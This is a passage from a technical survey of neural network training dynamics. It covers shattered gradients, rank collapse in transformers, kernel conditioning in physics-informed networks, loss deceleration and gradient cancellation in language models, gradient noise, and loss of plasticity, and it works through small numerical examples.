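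To test whether shattering causes poor results, Balduzzi and colleagues designed networks without it. They replaced each ReLU with a pair, one receiving x and the other −x, and gave the two opposite outgoing weights. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the network is linear at initialization and has the same input gradient everywhere. With up to 198 layers and no skip connections, these networks did about as well on new CIFAR-10 images as residual networks, while ordinary networks got steadily worse with depth.

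The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of shattering, because the new networks also started with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths and angles. It also measured accuracy on new images instead of training speed. According to Xiao and colleagues' analysis, a nearly diagonal kernel should harm generalization but not the ability to fit the training set, so part of the damage from shattering may be to generalization.

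### Rank collapse in transformers

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the representations of different tokens in the same text can become too similar. An attention layer replaces each token's representation with a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token. Other vectors, called queries and keys, determine the weights. With random initial parameters, a stack of these layers makes the representations more and more alike. This is called rank collapse because the matrix of representations has rank one when all the tokens have the same representation.

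*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) proves that the gradients of the query and key parameters are zero when collapse is complete, meaning that all token vectors are identical. These parameters affect the output only through the attention weights, and an average of identical vectors is the same whatever the weights. The proof assumes that attention initially gives every token equal weight, which becomes accurate when the queries and keys have many dimensions.

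Partial collapse also matters. If every pair of tokens has correlation ρ and there are n tokens, the squared length of an attention layer's gradient is proportional to

- (1 − ρ)² for the query and key parameters,
- 1 + ρ(n − 1) for the value parameters.

With 100 tokens, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 makes the query gradients 10 times smaller and the value gradients about 9.5 times larger. A single learning rate then works badly for one of these groups of parameters. The size of K can hide this problem, because K sums the contributions of all parameters and the value parameters may contribute more than before.

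Skip connections slow the collapse but don't prevent it in very deep transformers. Noci and colleagues derive formulas for the average correlation between tokens in a simplified transformer with linear units. These formulas give a correlation of 0.98 after 12 blocks for 100 tokens that start at right angles. If each attention and feed-forward layer's contribution is multiplied by 1/√12 before it is added to the skip connection, the correlation is about 0.02. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also describes nearly identical tokens after 12 layers, and finds that either dropout or similar scaling prevents the collapse. *Mind the Gap* (2024) identifies a separate form of collapse that comes from the length of the text instead of the number of layers.

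Noci and colleagues also tested whether unequal gradients help explain why transformers usually need Adam. They trained a standard transformer on a small German-to-English translation task and measured its BLEU score, which reflects similarity to reference translations. It scored 31.4 with SGD and 35.4 with Adam. Removing the normalization layers and scaling the contributions to the skip connections raised the SGD score to 32.8. Adding a factor that adjusts the size of the query and key gradients raised it to 35.7. Adam's advantage on this task therefore seems to come largely from its separate step sizes for different parameters, though Noci and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and expect other causes to matter too.

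### Keeping inputs distinct at great depth

Xiao and colleagues concluded that very deep and wide networks with a well-conditioned kernel seem to generalize poorly. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, identified a special case in which depth does not have to erase the differences between inputs. They studied networks with units such as tanh and sine at the end point of the critical line, where the initial biases are zero. At this point, the activations shrink slowly with depth, but the cosine between two inputs' activations settles at a value that still depends on the inputs.

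For infinitely wide networks with one output, they proved that as depth increases

Kᵢⱼ → ρᵢⱼ / A,

where ρᵢⱼ is the limiting cosine between the two inputs' activations, and A is 1 for sine and 2 for tanh. For inputs of moderate size, ρᵢⱼ is close to the cosine between the inputs themselves.

A good initialization can keep depth from making the kernel's conditioning worse, but the kernel is then about as well conditioned as the data. If the inputs are at right angles, all parts of the error shrink equally fast. If two inputs have a cosine of 0.99, the kernel for those two has a condition number of about 199, and the network still learns the difference between their targets slowly, because the initialization doesn't separate similar inputs.

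With the usual independent random weights, finite networks deviate from this limit by an amount that grows as the square root of depth divided by width. With orthogonal weight matrices, the relative deviations in the cosines depend on width but not on depth. Combette and colleagues confirmed this in sine networks with 128 layers of 256 units, where K had almost the same eigenvalues as the matrix of cosines when the weights were orthogonal. The theorem covers only fully connected networks with smooth, bounded units, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks or transformers.

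### Smooth patterns before fine detail

Even in a network of moderate depth, the kernel makes some targets faster to learn than others. Suppose four inputs lie evenly spaced around a circle, and K has 1 on the diagonal, 0.6 for neighbouring inputs and 0.3 for opposite ones. With a learning rate of 0.4, the errors shrink as follows.

| Errors around the circle | Eigenvalue | Steps to halve the error |
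|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | Gone after one step |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.7 | About 2 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.1 | About 17 |

A network learns the alternating pattern slowly because a step that lowers the output on one input also lowers it on the neighbouring inputs, where it needs to rise. In fully connected networks, smooth patterns generally lie along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues than rapidly varying patterns do. These networks therefore tend to learn the broad shape of a function long before its fine detail, which is called spectral bias.

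Combette and colleagues argue that the preference for smoothness comes from how the network receives its inputs. In the deep networks they studied, the kernel's leading eigenvectors are approximately the main patterns of variation in the input data. They considered one-dimensional inputs that a first layer converts into many sine waves with random frequencies. The network first learns frequencies near the value on which these random frequencies are centred, so it learns low frequencies first when that value is zero. Spectral bias can therefore depend on the input features, which the designer can change.

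### Physics-informed networks

Physics-informed neural networks, which approximate solutions of differential equations, show how an imbalance in the kernel can make training fail. Such a network takes a position x and returns an estimate u(x) of the solution. One term of its loss measures how badly u violates the equation, and another measures how far u is from the known values on the boundary. In the one-dimensional Poisson equation, for instance, u″ must equal f between 0 and 1, and u has given values at both ends. The boundary term is needed because adding any straight line to u leaves u″ unchanged.

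Wang, Yu and Perdikaris (2020) derived the kernel for this loss in *When and why PINNs fail to train*. One block, K_b, contains the dot products between output gradients at boundary points. Another, K_r, contains those between gradients of the equation's residual, the amount by which u violates the equation. The remaining blocks describe how the two terms affect each other. To measure how fast each term is learned, Wang and colleagues used the average eigenvalue of its block, which is the trace divided by the number of rows.

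For a Poisson problem, the eigenvalues of K_r at initialization were much larger than those of K_b. The network would therefore satisfy the equation quickly but fit the boundary values slowly, and in the meantime its solution could be wrong by a straight line. Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the two loss terms by these weights:

- boundary weight = tr(K) / tr(K_b),
- equation weight = tr(K) / tr(K_r).

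If the traces of K_b and K_r are 1 and 99, the weights are 100 and about 1.01. Both weighted traces are then 100, so the two terms have the same average speed if they have the same number of points.

For a Poisson problem with the solution sin(4πx), the rule gave a boundary weight of about 100. After 40,000 steps, the relative error was 0.0016, compared with 0.24 when both weights were 1. Wang and colleagues also tried fixed boundary weights from 1 to 500. The average error over ten runs fell until the weight reached about 100 and then fluctuated, so the weight computed from the kernel at initialization was nearly optimal.

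They then tested a wave equation with a deeper network and Adam. The kernel changed early in this run, so they recomputed the weights every 1,000 steps. After 80,000 steps, the relative error was 0.0017, compared with 0.45 in a run without this reweighting. Since only the weights differed between the two runs, this is good evidence that the imbalance caused most of the failure.

Large boundary weights also made the Poisson results vary more between runs. A large weight raises the largest eigenvalue and brings a fixed learning rate closer to the stability limit. This is a more likely cause than the imaginary eigenvalues that Wang and colleagues suggest weighting might give the kernel. If P is the diagonal matrix of positive weights, the weighted kernel KP has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P^½KP^½, which are real and never negative.

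### The limits of reweighting

The rule makes the average speeds equal, but learning can still be slow in some directions within a block. A block with eigenvalues of 10 and 0.001 has an average of about 5, but the error along the second eigenvector hardly shrinks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can't directly fix spectral bias.

The method remains in use, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) teach it as a way to balance the loss. *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, training with these weights drives the average squared residuals and the loss gradients to zero. It also shows how to approximate the weights with only one extra evaluation and backward pass per step.

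Whether the weights help depends on the problem. *Per-Loss Adapters for Gradient Conflict in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) compares them with a method that also gives each loss term some parameters of its own.

| Equation | Error with kernel weights | Error with the comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz | 0.00075 | 0.00059 |
| Klein–Gordon | 0.00158 | 0.00157 |

On a third equation, Allen–Cahn, the gradients of the loss terms did not conflict. Ordinary training reached an error of 0.00016, while training with the kernel weights reached 0.0010, about six times as much. Correcting an imbalance that isn't hindering training can therefore make the result worse.

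Other recent work adjusts individual directions within each loss term. *AutoBalance* (2025) rescales each term's gradient according to that term's curvature before adding the gradients. On a reaction-diffusion equation, adding this step to an existing training method reduced the mean squared error from 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) cites several studies in which second-order methods such as Gauss-Newton trained these networks faster than first-order methods did, and it extends the convergence theory to second-order methods for a class of linear equations.

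*Preconditioned Physics-Informed Neural Operator Training* (2026) traces the ill-conditioning to the differential equation. Differentiating sin(ωx) twice multiplies it by −ω², so a loss based on second derivatives weights rapid variation much more heavily than slow variation. Rescaling the whole loss term cannot correct this imbalance. According to the paper, second-order methods that account for this structure are the most effective remedy for networks that solve one equation, but they are infeasible for neural operators, which learn to solve a family of equations.

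## Why does progress slow while single examples still have large gradients?

An ill-conditioned kernel can make training slow from the first step. In language models, by contrast, the loss falls quickly for a few thousand steps and then far more slowly, even though individual tokens still have large gradients. These gradients may be cancelling one another, minibatch noise may obscure the small mean gradient that remains, or most of each step may be along steep directions without reducing the loss.

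### The bend in the loss curve

Mircea and colleagues trained six language models, with 14 million to 472 million parameters, for 262,144 steps of about half a million tokens each. They plotted the loss against the number of steps with logarithmic scales on both axes, where a straight line means that each doubling of the number of steps lowers the loss by the same percentage. Each curve had two nearly straight segments, with a bend between them at around step 5,000. A doubling lowered the loss by 11 to 15 percent before the bend, but by only 1 to 2 percent after it. Mircea and colleagues call this change loss deceleration.

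After the bend, the loss at step T is approximately

L(T) ≈ L_b × (t_b / T)^r,

where t_b and L_b are the step and the loss at the bend, and r is the slope of the later segment.

| Model size (parameters) | Loss at the bend | Step of the bend | Slope after the bend | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 5,900 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 37 million | 3.60 | 5,900 | 0.016 | 3.40 |
| 78 million | 3.38 | 5,900 | 0.020 | 3.15 |
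| 144 million | 3.25 | 6,000 | 0.023 | 2.99 |
| 285 million | 3.14 | 5,300 | 0.025 | 2.87 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 4,600 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 2.86 | 3,700 | 0.034 | 2.40 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 2.64 | 4,600 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

The two OLMo models come from another project, which saved too few checkpoints before the bend to study cancellation, so only their loss curves appear here. The larger model's loss curve bends later than the smaller one's, probably because its learning rate took 5,000 steps to reach its peak instead of 2,000.

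Larger models generally reach a lower loss before the bend and improve faster after it. But most of their advantage at the bend is already present at step 32. The 37-million-parameter model's loss was 0.76 lower than the 14-million-parameter model's at step 32 and 0.43 lower at step 4,096. Mircea and colleagues attribute this early lead to larger models having longer gradients at the start of training. Cancellation may therefore explain the slope after the bend, but not most of the difference in loss at the bend.

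### Measuring cancellation

To separate cancellation from a general shrinking of the changes, Mircea and colleagues compared the loss on each token at two checkpoints. Let Δℓᵢ be the change on token i, and n the number of tokens. The average size of the changes is

M = (|Δℓ₁| + … + |Δℓₙ|) / n,

and the destructive interference is

D = 1 − |Δℓ₁ + … + Δℓₙ| / (|Δℓ₁| + … + |Δℓₙ|).

D is 0 if every loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the changes cancel completely. Multiplying M by 1 − D gives the size of the change in the mean loss:

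|ΔL| = M(1 − D).

For example, suppose the losses on four tokens change by −1, −1, 0.9 and 0.9. Then M is 0.95, D is about 0.95, and the mean loss falls by only 0.05.

Mircea and colleagues measured these quantities on held-out text between step t and step 2t. During the bend, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which reduced 1 − D from 0.5 to 0.05 and slowed progress by a factor of ten. M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which slowed progress by only a further factor of 1.5. The models were still changing their predictions a great deal, but the gains on some tokens nearly cancelled the losses on others.

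They then applied the same formula to the gradients, one parameter at a time, and averaged the result over the parameters. It was already high at the start of training and approached its maximum at the bend. (Most of these measurements used a cheap substitute for per-token gradients. Exact gradients, which they computed for models of up to 144 million parameters, showed the same trend with even more cancellation.)

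D can be high even when no groups of examples have systematically opposing gradients. For 1,000 numbers of equal size and random signs, D averages about 0.975, so unrelated gradients can produce nearly as much cancellation, by this measure, as opposing ones. The formula also treats each parameter separately, so it gives less information about which examples conflict than the cosines in the gradient covariance matrix do.

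Mircea and colleagues tested whether the gradients account for the changes in loss. They moved each checkpoint different distances along its next update, recorded the loss on every token, and compared the actual changes with the linear prediction from each token's gradient. After the bend, the correlation between the two was close to 1.

This is good evidence about individual tokens but weaker evidence about the mean. Suppose the loss on a typical token changes by 0.1 in either direction and the linear prediction for the mean change is −0.001. If curvature adds 0.001 to the change on every token, it removes all the progress, yet the predicted and actual changes remain perfectly correlated.

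Cancellation within single steps doesn't explain when training slows. When Mircea and colleagues measured D over a single step instead of a doubling, it came close to its maximum on held-out text well before the bend. On the minibatch that produced the step, D rose until the bend and then fell, especially in larger models. How successive steps combine must therefore matter too, and Mircea and colleagues list the gap between one-step and many-step behaviour as a limitation of their study. They also note that opposing gradients may affect the optimizer's steps and through them M, but they analyse only the effect on D. All their experiments used transformer language models on typical web text.

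### Why larger models lose less to cancellation

In larger models, the gradients cancel more on average over the parameters, but the changes in loss cancel less after the bend. Both can be true because the average equally weights parameters that no update can use well and those where the examples largely agree.

Suppose a small network has 10 parameters, each with a D of 0.98. If the gradients have equal size, 51 percent of the examples pull each parameter one way and 49 percent the other. In a larger network with 1,000 parameters, the gradients cancel completely for 990, and the other 10 have a D of 0.5, so three quarters of the examples agree on each. Average cancellation is higher in the larger network, at 0.995. But a small step in any one of those 10 parameters can lower the loss on three quarters of the examples, compared with 51 percent for any parameter in the small network.

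In histograms of D over the parameters, Mircea and colleagues found that larger models had more parameters with relatively low cancellation, especially after the bend. This could explain why larger models have steeper slopes, but no one has yet tested this by adding or removing such parameters.

### Cause or description?

At any minimum of a smooth loss, the mean gradient is zero, so any gradients the individual examples still have must cancel exactly. Similarly, the identity |ΔL| = M(1 − D) implies that D must rise if the mean loss improves more slowly while the individual losses keep changing as much as before. Zero-sum learning may therefore restate the slowdown rather than explain it.

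This objection is stronger for text, because even a perfect model can't predict every word. Suppose the next word after a certain phrase is "tea" 70 percent of the time and "coffee" 30 percent of the time. A model computes p, its probability for "tea", from a single number called the logit. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is p − 1 when the next word is "tea" and p when it is "coffee".

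| p | Gradient for "tea" | Gradient for "coffee" | Mean gradient | D of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The gradients of single examples cancel more as the model approaches the correct answer, and they cancel completely when the model is perfect. Each gradient remains large because the next word is uncertain. In this case cancellation is a sign of success, and no change to the optimizer could usefully remove it.

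The smallest of the six models still has a loss of 4.05 at its bend, while the largest reaches 2.80 on the same kind of text. D is high whether the smallest model is close to the best that a model of its size can do or is in a region where improvement is possible but slow.

M fell by only a third, which rules out a large fall in M as the reason progress slowed. M would have fallen further if most units had died or if the model had fitted nearly every token. This result doesn't follow from the identity, and it shows that the models had not simply stopped changing.

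Evidence that cancellation slows training would have to come from changing the amount of cancellation and measuring the speed of training. The closest experiment compared optimizers on a model of 144 million parameters. The slope after the bend was 0.043 with AdamW, the standard method, and 0.050 with AdEMAMix, which also typically had lower D after the bend. With the Muon optimizer, the bend came at around step 1,600 instead of 5,650, and D also rose much earlier. So the bend and the cancellation depend on the optimizer as well as on the model and the data. But because of the identity, any optimizer that speeds up progress without raising M must also lower D, whatever the reason for the faster progress.

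*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) uses zero-sum learning to explain why language models adapt quickly to forecasting time series. In models already trained on text, the average cosine between the gradients of 32 held-out series was high from the first step, and the loss fell immediately. In randomly initialized models, the average stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, when the loss also began to fall. This comparison changes the starting parameters, so it is more informative than watching a single run, but it doesn't show that the gradients opposed each other, because gradients at right angles would also give an average near zero.

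Whatever causes the slow phase, training through it is still useful. Mircea and colleagues compared OLMo models at the same loss and found that the 1-billion-parameter model usually did better on other tasks after its bend than the 7-billion-parameter model did before or during its bend.

### Slow kernel directions as a rival explanation

The loss can fall more slowly over time even when the neural tangent kernel stays fixed, because the parts of the error that shrink quickly disappear early and leave the parts that shrink slowly.

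Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out the resulting curve for a linear model that imitates a network with a fixed kernel. They assume that the eigenvalue of the kth direction is proportional to k^(−b) and that its share of the initial loss is proportional to k^(−a). Learning the kth part then takes a time proportional to kᵇ, so after time t the model has learned roughly the first t^(1/b) parts. Adding up the shares of all the others gives

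L(t) ∝ t^(−(a−1)/b).

In one of their examples, a is 1.5 and b is 1.25, so the hundredth part takes about 316 times as long to learn as the first. The exponent for the loss is 0.4, so training ten times as long reduces the loss to about 40 percent of its earlier value. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) derives a similar separation into eigenvectors for several kinds of training, with and without random noise.

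A related theory concerns data set size and model size instead of training time. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, showed that if the ith eigenvalue of a linear model's kernel is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the final test loss falls as the data set size to the power −α, and as the number of parameters to the same power. Their models train until they reach the best possible fit, so this result can't explain slow optimization, even though a language model sees more data the longer it trains.

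Bordelon and colleagues also tested their theory on networks trained to distinguish images of living and non-living things. They measured a and b from the kernel at initialization and correctly predicted how the loss of the linearized networks fell with compute. Networks that trained normally improved faster because their kernels kept changing. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this change in a solvable model, where the kernel develops a new large eigenvalue in the direction of the target. Predictions based on a fixed kernel therefore get the shape of the loss curve right but can be wrong about how fast the loss falls.

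It also fails to give a bend. A power law is a single straight line on logarithmic axes, whereas the slope in language models falls about tenfold within a few thousand steps. One way to get a flatter segment is to add a floor, a loss that the model can't go below because of its size or the uncertainty of text. Mircea and colleagues set this floor to zero when they fitted their curves. Suppose instead that a model has a loss of 2.8, a floor of 2.5, and an excess over the floor that falls as t^(−1/3). The slope of its total loss on logarithmic axes is then

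⅓ × 0.3/2.8 ≈ 0.036,

almost the same as the 0.035 for the model with 472 million parameters. Part of the apparent slowdown may therefore come from including a constant in the plot. A floor on its own flattens the curve gradually, however, so it doesn't explain why the bend is so abrupt.

Slow kernel directions and opposing gradients are partly the same thing. The entries of the gradient Gram matrix add up to qᵀKq, which equals λ|q|² if the errors q lie along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ. If all the output gradients have length one, the diagonal entries add up to |q|², so the off-diagonal entries add up to (λ − 1)|q|², which is negative when λ is below 1. The loss gradients therefore oppose each other on balance when the remaining errors lie in these slow directions.

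But the two accounts make different predictions about the losses. Along a single eigenvector, a small step changes the loss on example i by

−ηqᵢ(Kq)ᵢ = −ηλqᵢ²,

which is never positive. The loss on every example falls a little, so M is small and D is zero. This is the opposite of what Mircea and colleagues observed. The uncertainty of text could account for the difference, because any step that improves the prediction for "tea" and "coffee" raises the loss on one of the two words. To find out, researchers could average the changes in loss over many tokens with similar contexts. If the cancellation disappeared, it would come from unpredictable words, and if it remained, different kinds of text would really be competing.

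### A slowdown from confident predictions

The softmax function, which converts a model's logits into probabilities, can also slow training on its own. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied a one-layer model that learns to match target distributions in which one outcome is far more likely than the rest. To match them, the model must make its logits large. Let β be the scale of the logits. When β is large but still well below its target value, the loss is approximately proportional to 1/β and its derivative to −1/β². Gradient descent therefore increases β at a rate proportional to 1/β², which gives

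β ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3).

Halving the loss takes eight times as much training. In this idealized model, increasing β lowers the loss on every input, so conflict between inputs doesn't cause the slowdown. The slowdown also doesn't require the data to follow a power law.

Liu and colleagues fitted this law, plus a floor, to the Pythia language models. Late in training the exponents were close to one third for every model size, but the early part of the curves didn't fit. OLMo models behaved similarly. Liu and colleagues thus describe the later segment with a constant exponent and a floor that depends on model size, while the other study uses a slope that depends on model size and no floor. Over a limited range of steps, both descriptions can match the data.

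Later work has refined the explanation. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds that late in training, the logits of Pythia models grow mainly in the attention layers, which also use softmax, rather than in the output layer. In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) show that for a one-layer classifier, the law for the loss holds even without gradient noise. They describe their mechanism as complementary to explanations based on the kernel's eigenvalues, so a real model could slow down for both reasons.

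### How much of the slowdown is noise?

The gradient noise scale, tr(Σ)/|g|², depends strongly on the length of the mean gradient g. Suppose half the examples have a gradient of 3 along a single parameter and half have −1. The mean is 1 and the variance is 4, so the noise scale is 4. If the gradients change to 2.1 and −1.9, the variance is still 4 but the mean is 0.1, so the noise scale is 400. The individual gradients are about as large as before, but a minibatch now needs 100 times as many examples to give an equally reliable direction.

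Researchers can estimate the noise scale without computing any per-example gradients. The expected squared length of a minibatch gradient is

|g|² + tr(Σ)/B,

where B is the number of examples. In the first case above, it is 5 for one example and 2 for four. Two such measurements are enough to solve for |g|² and tr(Σ). When several processors share a minibatch, each one's own gradient supplies the measurement for the smaller size at no extra cost.

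McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises during training as the loss falls. Aach and colleagues confirmed this in their collection of training runs and found that models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss. The noise scale reached tens of thousands of images for image classifiers but only hundreds for image generators. For one language model and batch size, raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 also changed the noise scale almost tenfold.

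The noise scale rises during a slowdown, but noise may not be the cause, because the noise scale also rises when the mean gradient shrinks for some other reason. A larger minibatch can test this, because it reduces only the noise. If the noise scale is a million tokens, increasing the minibatch from one million to four million tokens raises the gain per step from 50 to 80 percent of the maximum. A slowdown caused by noise should therefore become much weaker.

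Mircea and colleagues tried both sizes with their 144-million-parameter model and texts of 1,024 tokens. The bend moved only from step 5,120 to step 4,893, and the slope after it rose only from 0.033 to 0.038. They saw no clear change in D. The comparison is rough, because the formula for the gain assumes SGD with the best learning rate for each minibatch size. Even so, such small changes make it unlikely that minibatch noise is the main cause of the bend.

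There is also a limit to how much noise can slow a well-chosen run. McCandlish and colleagues derived the relation

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1,

where S is the number of steps and E the number of examples that a run needs to reach a given loss, and S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of each. They call E_min/S_min the critical batch size. A run at this size uses twice the minimum number of steps, so removing all the noise could at most halve its length.

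*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition instead of an exact estimate of the critical batch size, because the two can be far apart in language models. Merrill and colleagues directly measured the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. It started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. They used this result to enlarge the batch in stages while training a 1-billion-parameter model, which reached a slightly lower loss in 43 percent fewer steps.

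Noise also adds to the measured loss, even if the model has learned more, because random steps at a constant learning rate keep the parameters some distance from the bottom of the valley. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives both effects for a model with power-law eigenvalues. Its formula includes a term for how quickly the effect of noise from earlier steps fades, which depends on how the learning rate changes during training.

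*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It compares a run with regularization, which kept the effective learning rate higher, to a run without it. The regularized run ended with a higher loss when the learning rate fell only in a short final phase, but with a lower loss when that phase was three times as long. According to this account, the regularized run had learned more in both cases, but noise hid the difference until the learning rate had been low for long enough.

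The main runs by Mircea and colleagues used a constant learning rate after the initial rise, so their losses include some of this noise. When they repeated the runs with a falling learning rate, the largest model's final loss dropped from 2.80 to 2.69. The loss curve still bent, but at around step 3,700 instead of 4,600.

### Large gradients in steep directions

A large training gradient can bring little progress if most of it points up the walls of a narrow valley of the loss surface. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari et al., 2018) reported that the gradient soon lies mostly in the few directions where the Hessian has its largest eigenvalues. This suggested that learning might take place in these directions.

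A large gradient doesn't guarantee a large decrease in the loss. In the valley L = ½(100x² + y²), the gradient at x = 0.05 and y = 1 is (5, 1), and the steep x direction accounts for 96 percent of its squared length. A step with a learning rate of 0.02 takes x from 0.05 to −0.05, which leaves the x term of the loss unchanged, and y from 1 to 0.98. The loss falls by about 0.02, all of it from the change in y, while the first-order estimate of the decrease, η|g|², is 0.52.

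Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this on real networks in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* When they kept only the part of each update in the top Hessian directions, the training loss stopped improving. When they removed that part and kept the rest, training worked about as well as before. Similarly, in the valley, a step along x alone would leave the loss unchanged, and a step along y alone would achieve the entire gain. The gradient's direction therefore shows where the loss is steep, but lasting progress can come from quite different directions.

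Training can work in a small subspace if it is chosen differently. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) studies how a network's final parameters depend on its initial ones. In its experiments, training worked when restricted to about 300 directions in which training shrinks small differences between starting points, but made no progress when restricted to the much larger set of directions in which it leaves them almost unchanged.

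In full-batch training, the steep part of the gradient persists because the sharpness tends to settle near its limit of 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* named this state the "edge of stability". The parameters jump back and forth along the steep directions, like x in the example. The gradient stays large, but its steep part changes sign at every step and cancels over time. Because this cancellation is between steps, it can happen even if the gradients of all the examples point the same way.

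With minibatches, the learning rate also affects how much the gradients of different examples differ. Jastrzębski and colleagues define the "break-even point" as the moment early in training when SGD becomes unstable along the direction of highest curvature and the sharpness stops rising. With a higher learning rate, this happens earlier and at a lower sharpness. In their experiments, a higher learning rate also led to lower gradient variance afterwards and a better-conditioned Σ. The noise in the gradient therefore depends partly on the learning rate used early in training, and not just on the difficulty of the data.

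Steep directions can also arise when examples depend strongly on the same parameter but need it to move in opposite directions. Suppose two examples have the losses ½(10x − 1)² and ½(10x + 1)². Their mean is ½(100x² + 1), which has a curvature of 100. At the minimum, x = 0, the two examples' gradients are −10 and 10, so they cancel. Moving x to 0.05 lowers the first loss from 0.5 to 0.125 but raises the second from 0.5 to 1.125.

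Rosenfeld and Risteski found such groups in real data (*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, 2023). For instance, many pictures of aeroplanes contain a lot of sky, but so do some pictures of other things. A network that relies on the sky gets one group right and the other wrong. As training makes the network more sensitive to this feature, the valley between the groups narrows, and a small step to one side can greatly raise the loss on one group.

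If this process caused the bend in language models, the landscape should become sharper as training slows. Mircea and colleagues fitted a parabola to the loss along each update and found that the curvature peaked before the bend and then fell, most clearly in the larger models. They conclude that overshooting in increasingly narrow valleys does not cause the cancellation. Their measurement covers only the direction of the update, so it could miss a sharp direction that the updates barely enter. But such a direction would slow progress very little, because the learning rate stayed the same through the bend.

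## What do the matrices show in networks that can no longer learn new tasks?

When a network keeps training from its current parameters as the task changes, after enough changes it often learns worse than a fresh network. If a fresh network still learns each new task well, the trained network can't be slowing because little is left to learn, as it might be on a fixed task. Researchers change the task by shuffling the labels of a set of images at regular intervals, rearranging the pixels, or moving on to new classes. In reinforcement learning the task changes by itself, because the targets depend on the network's own changing predictions.

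The neural tangent kernel narrows down where the problem can lie. With the squared loss, plain gradient descent and the same inputs, small steps change the outputs in a way that depends only on K and the errors. If K had kept its initial value, the network would learn its tenth set of random labels about as fast as its first. A network that learns the tenth set much more slowly must therefore have a different kernel. (With Adam, running averages left over from the previous task could also be responsible.)

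Kernels change less in wider networks, so wider networks should lose less plasticity. Lyle and colleagues found this pattern in their 2023 paper, but even a convolutional network large enough to fill a graphics processor's memory lost some plasticity. Lewandowski and colleagues found that extra width and depth only delayed the loss.

### A trained copy and a random walk

Lyle and colleagues tested whether gradient descent makes a network harder to train, or whether any movement away from a carefully chosen initialization does. They started two copies of a network from the same random parameters. One copy learned a simple game by SGD, and the other took a random walk in which each step was as long as the corresponding training step. In the game, an agent sees a handwritten digit, chooses one of ten actions and receives a reward of 1 if the action matches the digit. The trained copy predicts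 the total future reward of each action. Its targets come partly from an older version of its parameters, which the researchers replaced every 5,000 steps.

The researchers then computed the gradient covariance matrix C on 512 inputs and sorted the inputs into ten clusters. Negative entries appeared in the trained network's matrix but not in the random-walk network's. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose in both networks, but the outliers, a few eigenvalues far above the rest, grew much faster in the trained network.

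The meaning of the negative entries depends on which loss the gradients come from. For the Hessian, the researchers used an artificial task whose targets are the network's current outputs plus random noise. They say they didn't use the game's own loss for the gradients either, because the two networks would obviously differ on it, but they don't name the loss they used for C. If they used the artificial task, the errors have random signs, so about half the off-diagonal cosines should be negative in both networks. The random-walk network could then lack visible negative entries only if its cosines were all close to zero. On this reading, training made the output gradients more collinear, and the random targets made some of the cosines negative.

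The comparison also doesn't control for how far each network moves from its starting point. Random steps mostly cancel, so 10,000 random steps of length 0.001 end about 0.1 from the start, while 10,000 steps of the same length in one direction end 10 away. The trained network probably moved much further than the one that took random steps, so distance alone may explain part of the difference.

Copies from later in training learned the probe task more slowly, which is more direct evidence that learning had become harder. Lyle and colleagues noticed more interference between minibatches in these runs, but also that the loss sometimes rose on the same minibatch that was used to compute the step. Conflict with other minibatches can't explain that rise. With plain gradient descent, it means the step was too long for the curvature, so both opposing gradients and a sharper loss landscape seem to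 have slowed the later copies.

### Four kernels

In their 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues compared the kernels of four networks on samples of 64 inputs.

| Network | Structure of the kernel |
|---|---|
| Freshly initialized | Smaller cosines between different inputs |
| Trained for a few hundred steps on targets with a large mean | Close to a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one matrix |
| ReLU network trained on repeatedly shuffled labels | Blocks along the diagonal, with many dead units |
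| The same with leaky ReLU units | Similar blocks, but less extreme |

A leaky ReLU has a small slope for negative inputs, so it can't die the way a ReLU can. In all three trained networks, the off-diagonal part of the kernel was close to a low-rank matrix. The lengths of the output gradients also varied more between inputs than in the fresh network, which can worsen the conditioning of K without affecting the cosines.

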